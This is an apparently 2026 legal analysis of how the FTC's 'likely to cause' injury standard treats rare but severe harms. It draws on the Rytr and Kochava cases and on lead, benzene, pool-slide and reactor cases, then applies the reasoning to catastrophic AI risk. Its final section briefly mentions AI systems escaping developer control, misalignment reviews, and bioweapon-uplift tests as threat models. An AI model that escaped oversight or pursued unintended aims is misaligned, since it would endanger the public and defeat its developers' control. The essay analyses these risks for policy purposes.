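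The finding that *any* injury was unlikely seems too strong. By the complaint's figures, Rytr's heaviest users generated at least 480,000 reviews in total. If they posted only one in a hundred, 4,800 would be online. It is hard to imagine an honest reason for one person to generate 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services, and Holyoak acknowledged in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them.

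Holyoak's point about evidence is still a good one. The Commission had the text of some of the drafts and could have searched review sites for them, but it described no such search in the complaint. A prediction deserves less trust when investigators could have checked it fairly easily and apparently did not.

The Rytr complaint might have survived in Winmill's court if the Commission had shown that people who mass-produced reviews with similar tools usually posted them. With that evidence, the Commission might not have needed a posted Rytr review, just as it did not need an example of harm from Kochava's own data. The complaint mostly lacked evidence about what users do.

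The remedies also differed. The Commission wanted Kochava to remove sensitive locations from its data, and Winmill cited how narrow that request was when he found that the benefits of selling such data did not plausibly outweigh the harm. Rytr had to give up the whole feature, including its honest uses. Limiting the number of reviews per subscriber would have stopped most of the suspicious activity with much less disruption for everyone else.

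### Liability for possible misuse of an AI system

Under either approach, the Commission cannot ban an AI system as unfair merely because someone could misuse it. It has a much better case if misuse is predictable. Winmill relied on *Neovi*, the case about unverified checks. The Ninth Circuit held in that case that a company can be responsible for practices that contribute to other people's schemes if the injury was "a predictable consequence". The commissioners who set aside the Rytr order did not discuss *Neovi*.

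It is less clear whether the company must also know about the misuse. Ferguson's dissent would require knowledge before a company is liable for its part in someone else's unfair or deceptive practice. Section 5(n) contains no such requirement, and the commissioners discussed knowledge only under deception when they set aside the Rytr order. A developer's knowledge would still be useful evidence in an unfairness case, because a company that has read reports of criminals using its product will struggle to argue that the next crime was unpredictable.

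Suppose an AI system can help people break into company networks. A simple estimate of the chance of harm from one user is

chance that the user attempts an attack × chance that the system gives effective help × chance that the attack then succeeds

If 1 user in 10,000 attempts an attack, the system gives effective help half the time, and 1 in 10 of those attacks succeeds, the risk is 5 in a million per user, or about five expected successful attacks among a million users. To be fair to the developer, the Commission should subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without the system.

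A laboratory test of the system's abilities mainly informs the second number. The first depends on who uses the system and what they want, and the third depends partly on how well the targets defend themselves. A test can therefore prove that a system is able to produce dangerous instructions without proving that anyone will use them or that an attack would succeed. Similarly, Rytr's records proved that subscribers had generated reviews but not that they had posted them. Records of actual attempts, or of attacks with comparable systems, would help in estimating the first and third numbers.

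Benefits also matter, and most AI systems have many lawful uses. The commissioners wrote in the Rytr reversal that consumers benefit from new tools even though almost all tools also have illegal uses. The Commission would find it easier to require a developer to block a few dangerous requests than to withdraw the system.

### The Commission's position in 2025 and 2026

When the Commission reversed the Rytr order, Christopher Mufarrige, the director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, said the law does not allow the agency to condemn a technology because it "potentially could be used in a problematic manner". He said the agency was targeting "fraud and tangible consumer harm". The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, took this to mean that the Commission will require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness authority.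 Fox Rothschild, in *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), saw a move away from tools that people could misuse and towards those who publish fake reviews. The Commission had also written to companies to remind them of its 2024 rule against such reviews.

The Kochava settlement complicates that account. Less than five months after the Rytr reversal, the Commission obtained a ban on selling sensitive location data in a case that partly concerned what Kochava's customers might do with the data. Some of the alleged harm was an intangible loss of privacy, which does not fit easily with Mufarrige's emphasis on "tangible" harm. However, an earlier Commission brought the case, and the present commissioners' agreement to settle it is weaker evidence of their views than a decision to bring it would have been.

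In the *Rytr* reversal, the commissioners quoted the words "is likely to cause" and faulted their predecessors for failing to allege facts that showed a likelihood of injury. They did not say that someone must already have been hurt, or how likely an injury must be. They neither endorsed nor rejected the statement in *LabMD* that a large enough injury can qualify at a low likelihood. *Rytr* concerned fake reviews, which may cost a shopper the price of a bad shampoo, so the commissioners had no reason to consider a misuse that could kill people.

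The Commission reached opposite conclusions about the same complaint within about a year, and no court ruled on either conclusion.

### The case against waiting for victims

Consumer Reports (2024) urged the Commission to approve the original Rytr settlement, arguing that the tool was likely to cause "substantial and foreseeable consumer injury". The best legal support for this view is the phrase "or is likely to cause", which would add little if the Commission always had to show that someone had already been injured.

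Victims can also be hard to find. Someone who hires a bad moving company because of a fake review may never learn that the review was fake, let alone which program wrote it. Someone whose stalker bought location data is unlikely to know who sold it. If a practice has harmed 100 people and each has a 1% chance of tracing the harm to its source, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. An absence of known victims is therefore weak evidence of safety when the harm is hard to trace, and a strict requirement to identify victims would favour companies whose practices are hardest to detect.

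In Notice & Comment's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, former FTC officials Stephanie Nguyen and Robin Moore and their co-author Seth Frotman argue that regulators should act "upstream" by asking whether a company needs to collect certain data at all. They read the Kochava rulings as establishing that a likelihood of harm is enough. That is a fair reading of the 2024 ruling, but the Commission lost in 2023 because it had alleged only that harm was possible.

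Acting early also has drawbacks. Holyoak warned that other companies pay attention to settlements and may drop useful products for fear of being next, even when the Commission's theory would have failed in court. If the Commission acts against ten tools on weak evidence and only one turns out to be harmful, users of the other nine lose something without gaining any protection. These losses are also hard to see, because nobody can count the products that companies decided not to build.

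Kochava offers a reasonable compromise. The Commission had to show that similar data had hurt people, but not that the company's own data had. This should allow early action on most consumer products, because few are entirely new and something similar has usually hurt someone already.

The compromise helps much less with a harm that has never happened. The Commission would then have to rely on tests, near misses or a model of how the harm could occur. Winmill had actual cases of harm to consider and did not have to decide whether such evidence would be enough.

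## How other federal law treats remote but severe harm

Other federal agencies have acted against harms that had never happened, or that almost never do, and the companies they regulate have often sued. Judges have therefore had to decide how probable a cancer, a paralysing injury or a nuclear accident must be before an agency may act. Their answers depend on the wording of the statute and the consequences of the decision. A court can accept a far lower probability when deciding whether an agency should study a danger than when deciding whether the agency may restrict the source.

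### Lead in gasoline

The strongest support for a sliding scale comes from *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules. At the time, about 90% of American gasoline contained lead, which raised its octane rating. Lead is poisonous in high concentrations, and cars emitted about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also swallowed lead in food, and some small children ate flakes of old lead paint, so it was very hard to tell how much of the lead in anyone's blood came from exhaust.

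Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The EPA Administrator took this to mean that the emissions present "a significant risk of harm". In 1973 he ordered refiners to cut lead in stages over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Ethyl, which made lead additives, argued that he could act only if harm was "probable".

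Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for five of the nine judges, admitted that the dictionary favoured Ethyl. He still upheld the rule, because he thought danger consisted of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity". On this view, either a small chance of great harm or a large chance of lesser harm can endanger the public.

Wright relied partly on *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), in which a company was dumping asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. There was evidence that inhaling such fibres causes cancer, but only an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that swallowing them does. The Eighth Circuit, another appeals court, still held that the company was endangering health and ordered it to stop within a reasonable time. Wright concluded that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm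 to be avoided", which, read literally, means that only the probability of harm multiplied by its magnitude matters.

In a footnote, Wright confined the idea to "reasonable limits" and gave the example of a nuclear disaster so improbable that regulators had needed to give it only minimal attention. He also declined to decide how remote a harm could be and still count, because the Administrator had found a *significant* risk, more certain than the one in *Reserve Mining*. So *Ethyl* is good authority that "endanger" doesn't require probable harm, but it leaves open how far severity can make up for a low probability.

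Ethyl also argued that plagues and storms count as dangers because their effects are well known, whereas nobody had seen leaded exhaust cause a disaster. Wright replied that a new kind of threat never has a record of past disasters, and that Congress wanted the EPA to act before the first one. None of the FTC's unfairness cases addresses unprecedented harm so directly. The threat from leaded exhaust was only partly new, however, because doctors had long known what lead does to the body. The dispute was about how much of that lead came from cars.

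Four judges dissented. Judge Wilkey, joined by two of the others, was willing to assume that the EPA had read the statute correctly but thought its evidence was poor. The EPA had theorized that children were at risk because lead from exhaust settles in dust, which toddlers then swallow. Wilkey quoted an acknowledgment in an internal EPA memo that none of the studies it cited on this point directly linked exhaust lead to harm in anyone. Even a judge who accepts a sliding scale can therefore reject a rule because the agency has not shown that the risk exists.

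### The added risk of a wildfire

Twenty years later the same court applied a similar idea to standing, the requirement that a person suing in federal court have an injury that is "actual or imminent, not conjectural or hypothetical". The case concerned the Kootenai National Forest in Montana, where beetles were killing pines and the dead trees were becoming fuel for fires. The Forest Service chose to allow 90 million board feet of logging. A group of towns, a lumber company and two nonprofits wanted 151 million, partly because they feared a catastrophic fire.

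By the Service's own figures, its plan would reduce the area with high-risk fuel by 5.4%, while the challengers' plan would reduce it by 14.2%. The chosen plan would therefore leave about 10% more of this fuel in the forest. The trial judge dismissed the added danger as "mere speculation".

Judge Williams disagreed in *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996). Almost anything a person does, short of deliberately starting a fire, only changes the probability of one, so a court that refused to consider probabilities could never hear a claim about fire risk. Williams reasoned that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the increase in its probability needs to be for someone to sue over it. He cited a case in which another appeals court had let a village sue over a radio tower that might worsen flooding, because "even a small probability of injury" was enough.

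The plaintiffs then lost, mostly on the merits, and the Forest Service could keep its plan. They had shown only that they were entitled to a hearing. No one had estimated the chance of a catastrophic fire under either plan. Williams inferred a change in risk from figures for the change in fuel.

Still, the Forest Service's table connected the decision to the chance of harm, which the FTC did not do in its first complaint against Kochava.

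### Benzene in the workplace

The Supreme Court took a stricter approach in July 1980, about five months before the FTC signed the 1980 Statement, in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia in workers who breathe a lot of it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had limited exposure to 10 parts per million of air and wanted to lower the limit to 1. It had little evidence of harm at the existing limit, but its policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

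OSHA estimated that its benzene standard would require employers to invest about $266 million, spend up to $205 million in the first year and then pay about $34 million annually. Only 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result. In the part of the refining industry that made benzene, the initial cost came to $82,000 for each worker protected.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a new OSHA exposure limit by five votes to four. Congress had authorised standards that were "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since driving a car and breathing city air carry risks but people do not call them unsafe. Before setting a new limit, OSHA had to find that the existing one left workers facing a significant risk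 of harm, and it had not done so.

Stevens gave two examples to explain when a risk is "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly is not significant. But if regularly breathing gasoline vapour with 2% benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well call that risk significant. The harm in both examples is death, so Stevens distinguished them by probability alone, and even a fatal harm could be too unlikely to count.

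The examples have less authority than their fame suggests. Four justices supported the requirement of a significant risk, and only three of them joined the passage with the odds. That passage also leaves a gap of a factor of a million between its examples. The tractors' figure of 9 in a million falls near the middle of that gap, and Stevens did not indicate whether a risk of that size would be significant.

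Taken literally, the odds in the first example apply to each *drink*. If 200 million people each took one drink a day, they would take 73 billion drinks a year, and about 73 people would die. Each person's risk over 70 years would be about 1 in 39,000. Stevens probably didn't intend this, but the example shows that odds mean little unless one knows what they apply to. The same problem arises with "likely" in Section 5(n), which could refer to the chance of harm to each customer or to anyone at all.

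OSHA might have won on a different argument. An industry witness had estimated that, on the most cautious assumptions, benzene at current levels would kill at most two people every six years in a workforce of 30,000. Over a 45-year working life that would be 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 for each worker, which is half of Stevens's figure of one in a thousand. But OSHA rejected the estimate and never found that a risk of this size was significant. Stevens expressed no opinion on whether OSHA could have made that finding.

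### How sure the agency must be

Stevens also distinguished the chance that a worker will get ill from the agency's confidence that its estimate of that chance is correct. OSHA had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure presented a significant risk, but the risk itself could be far below 50%.

This test can lead to different decisions than expected harm would. Suppose scientists think there is a 60% chance that one chemical kills 1 in 1,000 of the workers who breathe it, and a 20% chance that another kills 1 in 100. Otherwise both are harmless. A worker's average risk of death is about 1 in 1,700 for the first chemical and 1 in 500 for the second, so an agency that considered only expected harm would regulate the second one first. Under Stevens's test it could regulate the first, if 1 in 1,000 is significant, but not the second, because the second is probably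 harmless.

Marshall and the other three dissenters would have upheld OSHA's limit. OSHA had argued that a heavier burden would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens disagreed, saying that OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Powell, who agreed with most of Stevens's opinion, added that OSHA may rely on the weight of expert opinion when no method can produce a reasonable number. But Powell would also have required the costs of a standard to bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits, a question Stevens left open.

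Industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, and if any possible risk from any of them were enough to justify regulation, OSHA could regulate almost at will. Stevens also thought that such a broad grant of power might be unconstitutional, so he preferred a reading that avoided the problem. Justice Gorsuch's remarks about Section 5 in *Trump v. Slaughter* reflect a similar worry.

### Swimming pool slides

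The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates the hazards of ordinary goods, so its work is closer to the FTC's than the regulation of benzene is. Each of its standards had to be "reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury". One of its early standards covered swimming pool slides. The CPSC (1976) was mainly concerned about adults who went down headfirst, usually on their first try, and hit their heads on the bottom. It required warning signs that mentioned paralysis and, on large slides, a chain across the ladder to keep children from using them in deep water.

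Judge Roney wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1978), a case about a safety standard for swimming pool slides. The CPSC had found eleven cases of paraplegia in six years. A trade association put the risk at about one in 10 million, lower than the average person's risk of being killed by lightning. Aqua Slide, which had made 95% of the 350,000 slides in use, had asked for a standard in the hope of avoiding a ban, but then objected to the signs and the chain that the standard required.

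Roney didn't hold that this risk was too remote. He adopted a balancing test from an earlier case about bicycles. Under that test, a court weighs the severity of an injury, adjusted for its likelihood, against the burden of the rule. Paraplegia is so terrible, he wrote, that almost any standard that really promised to reduce it would seem reasonably necessary. Courts had found other remote risks unreasonable, including a steering defect in Cadillacs, but in those cases the remedy promised to eliminate the danger.

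The CPSC lost because it had only an untested theory that the signs would work. Because the injury was so rare, Roney required evidence that the rule would reduce it, and the court set aside the signs, the chain and the installation instructions. In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive Corp. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1978), Judge Wisdom agreed with the result but thought the majority would mislead the agency about the evidence it needed for a warning. The CPSC published a revised standard that December.

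This requirement is hard to meet for a rare injury. There were eleven cases in six years, so even if every slide in the country had a sign and the signs halved the injuries, they would prevent about one case a year. It would take many years to distinguish that improvement from chance. A sensible test would count how many people slid headfirst after reading the sign.

The one-in-10-million figure is also unclear, because Roney gave it once as the risk to adults who slide headfirst and once as the risk to slide users in general, without saying what period it covered. The CPSC had found about 31 cases of paraplegia per million slides in six years, while the FTC found serious injuries on about 9 in a million Harvester tractors in more than forty years. Measured per product, the slides were more dangerous, although one court set aside a warning for them and the FTC found the lack of a warning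 about the tractors unfair.

### Reactor accidents and the duty to study them

Lead, benzene and pool slides harm people more or less separately, while a nuclear accident is a shared risk for everyone near the plant. Many of the cases about such accidents arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before approving it. An agency that has studied the effects properly can approve the action even if those effects are bad.

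Early rulings allowed regulators to consider very improbable disasters only briefly. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), the D.C. Circuit accepted minimal consideration of the worst class of reactor accident because such an accident was so unlikely. In 1983, the Second Circuit deferred to the Department of Transportation, which had weighed a "catastrophic" harm against an "infinitesimal probability". In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the Third Circuit treated "remote and speculative" as the test for excluding a risk from consideration.

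The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relied on the Carolina case to defend a 2010 decision about used reactor fuel. The fuel is hot and intensely radioactive when it leaves a reactor, and plants keep most of it in deep pools of water. It can catch fire if exposed to air. The NRC decided that plants could store it safely for sixty years after their licences expired, up from thirty. The agency did not examine the consequences of a pool fire because it judged the probability too low for them to outweigh.

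In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), Chief Judge Sentelle rejected this approach. An agency generally must examine both the probability of a harm and its consequences. It may skip the consequences only if the harm is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero. Sentelle did not think the Carolina case supported the NRC, because the earlier court had distinguished between recognising that an accident is improbable and ignoring its consequences.

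The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the chance of a pool fire is one in a million per year. The expected harm is $1,000 a year if a fire would do $1 billion of damage, and $500,000 a year if it would do $500 billion. Nobody can tell from the probability alone which figure is right or whether either matters.

Sentelle also rejected the challengers' argument that the NRC had to prepare a full environmental statement for any risk it could not call remote and speculative. He wrote that the expected harm may still be insignificant once the agency has weighed the consequences by their likelihood. But he criticized the NRC's reasoning about leaks from the pools. Earlier leaks had done little harm, but that might have been due to the particular sites or to luck, and it did not establish that leaks over the coming decades would be harmless.

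The NRC then prepared a fuller study, which the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld. The states and environmental groups had won a better analysis of the danger but no right to have it eliminated.

### Review after Seven County

The Supreme Court has since told judges to be less demanding. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a planned crude-oil railway in Utah. *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA* (Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Court held that the agency approving the line did not have to consider the effects of drilling for the oil or refining it. The vote was 8–0. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer to an agency's choices about the depth and breadth of a study if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the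 Court also recognised that a faulty study does not always require a judge to cancel the approval.

The justices disagreed about how much this changed. Justice Sotomayor, concurring, thought the result followed from earlier cases, and the law firm Fredrikson expects lower courts to disagree as well. The Court excused the agency from studying drilling and refining because they were separate from the railway. Nobody had argued that they were unlikely to happen, so the ruling was not about low probabilities.

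The first part of an answer for catastrophic risks came in July 2026. The NRC had found that severe reactor accidents during extended operation would have a "small" environmental impact, because an accident with grave consequences was extremely unlikely. In an appendix of more than 100 pages, it weighted the consequences by their probability. Its estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the cautious upper limits it had used in 1996.

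Two environmental groups objected that the NRC had not properly considered ageing parts or the effect of climate change on storms and floods. In *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), Judge Garcia held that the groups had standing because some of their members lived near reactors, but ruled against them. Although old parts and bigger storms might make an accident more likely, the NRC had explained that its risk estimate would have to rise more than a hundredfold to undermine the finding, and the groups had offered no estimate near that. Garcia distinguished the 2012 ruling because this time the NRC had studied the accidents themselves, and he cited *Seven County* in deferring to the agency's choices about how closely to examine each cause.

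Considering both probability and consequences is therefore still part of the law, but judges will check the estimates less closely. The reduced scrutiny matters for catastrophes because the answer depends heavily on a probability that nobody can observe directly. A hundredfold margin is ample protection against a mistake about how often pumps fail, but less protection against a kind of accident that nobody thought to include in the model.

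### How the wording compares with Section 5(n)

| Law | Key words | What a remote risk required | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, fuel additives | "will endanger" | A significant risk, with severity considered alongside probability | The EPA could cut lead in stages |
| Standing to sue | "actual or imminent" injury | A small increase in probability, if the harm is drastic | A hearing |
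| Workplace safety law | "safe or healthful employment" | A significant risk, which the agency must show is more likely than not to exist | The Court struck down the limit |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | "unreasonable risk of injury" | A risk that outweighs the burden, and evidence that the rule will reduce it | The court set aside the warning rule |
| NEPA | "significantly affecting" the environment | A probability that is not effectively zero | A study of the consequences |
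| Section 5(n) | "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury" | Unsettled | An order or a rule, if the other conditions are met |

The FTC cannot simply borrow *Ethyl*'s reasoning. "Endanger" and "unreasonable risk" refer to risk, and a person can be in danger without ever being hurt, but section 5(n) requires that injury itself be likely. When Congress enacted section 5(n) in 1994, *Ethyl* was eighteen years old, and Congress could have told the FTC to act against practices that "endanger" consumers. It instead chose "likely", which ordinarily refers to probability alone. That choice is probably the best argument these cases provide for a probability floor.

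The FTC can reply that the commissioners' phrase in footnote 12, "a significant risk of concrete harm", is very close to the EPA's "a significant risk of harm", which the D.C. Circuit had held to require less than probable harm. If Congress adopted the footnote, it may have adopted that meaning too. But the commissioners cited no case there, so it is only a guess that they had *Ethyl* in mind. Stevens had also used "significant risk" to *limit* an agency five months before the footnote. At most, the history suggests a minimum probability somewhere below even odds.

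Section 202 of the Clean Air Act also used the word "likely". It let the EPA limit car emissions that cause, or are "likely to cause", air pollution that "endangers" health. The companies in *Ethyl* read this as permission to regulate a likely danger. Wright disagreed, because "likely" described only the step from exhaust to pollution, and the pollution still had to endanger people. Congress had allowed for uncertainty at both steps. Section 5(n) has one step, from the practice to the injury, and "likely" applies to it. It could have the effect of "endangers" only if a danger counted as an injury in itself, and in *LabMD* the commissioners declined to adopt that as a general rule.

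The agencies' roles differ as well. Wright gave the EPA's reading of its statute "great deference", which the FTC can no longer expect after *Loper Bright*. He also treated risk assessment as partly a policy choice that Congress had left to an agency with a scientific staff and a long public rulemaking. The FTC more often has to prove a case against one company.

### What carries over to "likely" injury

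These cases are more useful to the FTC for weighing an injury against a practice's benefits than for deciding whether the injury meets the threshold. Under the slide test, severity and likelihood are weighed together against the burden of a rule, much as they are in the Hand formula, and Sentelle required the NRC to consider both before calling a risk insignificant. The FTC can do the same when it compares injury with benefits. That approach fits the reading of Section 5(n) as a low threshold followed by a weighing of costs and benefits.

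The cases give little support to multiplying probability by magnitude with no minimum probability. Wright, who went furthest toward that approach, still insisted on reasonable limits. Stevens would have disregarded a one-in-a-billion chance of death, and even under NEPA an agency may stop when the probability is effectively zero. None of them set a minimum probability for severe harm, and it would be a mistake to treat Stevens's one in a billion, or the pool slides' one in 10 million, as that minimum.

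The required probability seems to fall as the consequences of the decision become milder. A plaintiff needs only a modest increase in the risk of a disastrous fire to get a hearing, and an agency must study any accident whose probability is more than effectively zero. But employers should not have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars unless the agency can show a significant risk. Wright similarly thought it reasonable that another part of the Clean Air Act required proof of actual harm before the EPA could list a pollutant, because a listing set off so much disruptive regulation. FTC orders range from a one-line warning to a ban, but Congress used the same word, "likely", for all of them.

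The FTC can still match the remedy to the risk after it has met that threshold. The Eighth Circuit gave the mining company time to stop dumping because the danger was uncertain, and the EPA reduced lead gradually. Under the slide case, the rarer an injury is, the more the agency needs evidence that its remedy will work. Section 5(n) doesn't contain the words "reasonably necessary", but an order that prevents no injuries would be hard to defend in any comparison of costs and benefits.

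As in the Kochava case, indirect evidence could substitute for evidence of known victims. The EPA had studies of lead in blood, and the Eighth Circuit had evidence about workers who inhaled asbestos.

There is much less authority for restricting a company's conduct because of a shared risk. In the wildfire and reactor cases, the courts were deciding who could sue and what an agency had to study. *Reserve Mining* comes closest, because everyone who drank the water faced the same uncertainty. If the medical theory was right, the fibres in the water endangered people in several towns at once, and if it was wrong, they would give nobody cancer. The court ordered the company to stop despite this uncertainty, but it acted under a statute about "endangering" health and had evidence that similar fibres caused cancer when inhaled.

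## The expected-harm argument applied to catastrophic AI

An AI catastrophe would be a shared risk, the kind on which the courts have given the FTC least help. If a system helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped its developer's control, it could harm nearly everyone at once, including people who had never used it. The case for calling the developer's conduct unfair runs like this:

1. A practice can meet the injury clause of Section 5(n) because its expected harm is large, even if the harm will probably never happen.
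2. By training or releasing a powerful AI system, a developer adds something to the probability of a catastrophe.
3. A catastrophe would kill or injure a vast number of people.
4. The expected injury is therefore substantial, even if the added probability is tiny.
5. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
6. The benefits to consumers and competition do not outweigh it.

The statute's wording and the rulings favour a probability floor, so the argument's first step is doubtful. The argument fails if the floor is near even odds, but if the floor is a few percent or less, it depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Many published estimates are not tiny. If they are right and apply to a particular company's conduct, the Commission has less need of an argument about tiny odds.

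### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The most widely quoted figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

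The survey question had no deadline, and it combined extinction with a loss of power that might leave everyone alive. People who publish AI research are not necessarily good at predicting AI's effects. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey, while AI Impacts, which ran it, has defended its methods in an *FAQ*.

In forecasting tournaments, participants explain their reasoning and respond to each other, which is meant to make their answers more careful. In one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Those records cover events a year or two away, so they are little evidence of skill at forecasting the end of the century.

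The Forecasting Research Institute put related questions to a panel in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of AI causing one by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The corresponding chances by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. The experts gave a much higher chance, 62%, that AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

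Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a higher but vaguer figure. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he said he hated the term and put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That description could include outcomes in which nobody dies, such as mass unemployment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier statement that is closer to catastrophe, in which he gave a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

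METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, considered a much narrower question. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

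METR had much fuller access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

| Who | What might happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
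| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity in five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
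| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No deadline | 25% |
| METR, October 2026 | Catastrophic harm from misalignment in one company's models | As of July 2026 | "Low" |

Amodei's 25% and METR's "low" are compatible because Amodei was talking about everything AI from any developer might do, while METR was judging one company's models in one summer. The FTC would normally bring a case against one company over one practice, so METR's question is closer to the one the Commission would have to answer.

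The result also depends on who answers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event was asked nearly the same question as the researchers and gave a median answer of about 50% before the event began. These people had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 AI models, and their median answer was 10%. Kauk warns that the models were probably repeating published polls, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

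### Whether expert opinion is enough

In footnote 52 of the tractor decision, the Commission allowed itself to use the most probative indirect evidence when it has no experience of a hazard. Expert forecasts can help here because they at least attach a number to the risk, which the Commission failed to do in its first complaint against Kochava. Justice Powell's opinion in the benzene case also gives some support for relying on such forecasts.

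A test of tank pressure would have given the Commission evidence about Harvester's tractors, but a survey about "future AI advances" provides no information about a particular developer, model or safeguard. The answers ranged from 0% to 70%, which also suggests that the researchers had no common method. A court would probably accept such forecasts as background, but it is hard to see how the Commission could use them to show that one company's product was likely to injure anyone.

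Tests of actual systems are better evidence. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people with biological weapons, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse the models (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Like tests of how easily fuel ignites, these trials measure one step on the way to the harm. The blocked attempts suggest that some users may want to take that step. The Commission would still need to estimate how often an attempt would get past the safeguards and produce a working weapon.

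A developer would presumably cite METR's conclusion that the risk was low, though "low" doesn't specify a probability. Most people would call a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster low, but if the disaster killed every US resident, expected deaths would be 340,000.

Some experts doubt that developers are adding to the risk of catastrophe at all. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of their own machinery, but argues that this is far from self-sustaining growth in intelligence. Klainerman compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but cannot assemble a living cell. The comparison is relevant to the fear of runaway self-improvement, but much less so to a pandemic that a person starts with AI's help, because the person supplies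 the goal and the AI doesn't need to improve itself.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the danger below 0.01%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A probability of 0.01% would mean 34,000 expected deaths in the United States. So if the Commission only had to multiply probability by magnitude, it could accept a leading sceptic's estimate and still find a substantial injury, which is a reason to be suspicious of the multiplication. Under a probability floor, the difference between LeCun's figure and Amodei's could decide the case.

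### Separate risks and one shared risk

The United States has about 340 million residents. If each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 340 whether the risks are separate or shared, but the likely outcomes are very different.

| Each resident's chance of death | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies, separate risks | Chance that anyone dies, shared risk |
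|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.4 million | Almost 100% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 340 | Almost 100% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.34 | About 29% | 0.0000001% |

If each person faces a separate one-in-a-million risk, between 300 and 380 people will probably die. If everyone shares a single one-in-a-million risk, either everyone dies or nobody does, so the expected 340 deaths is not a possible outcome.

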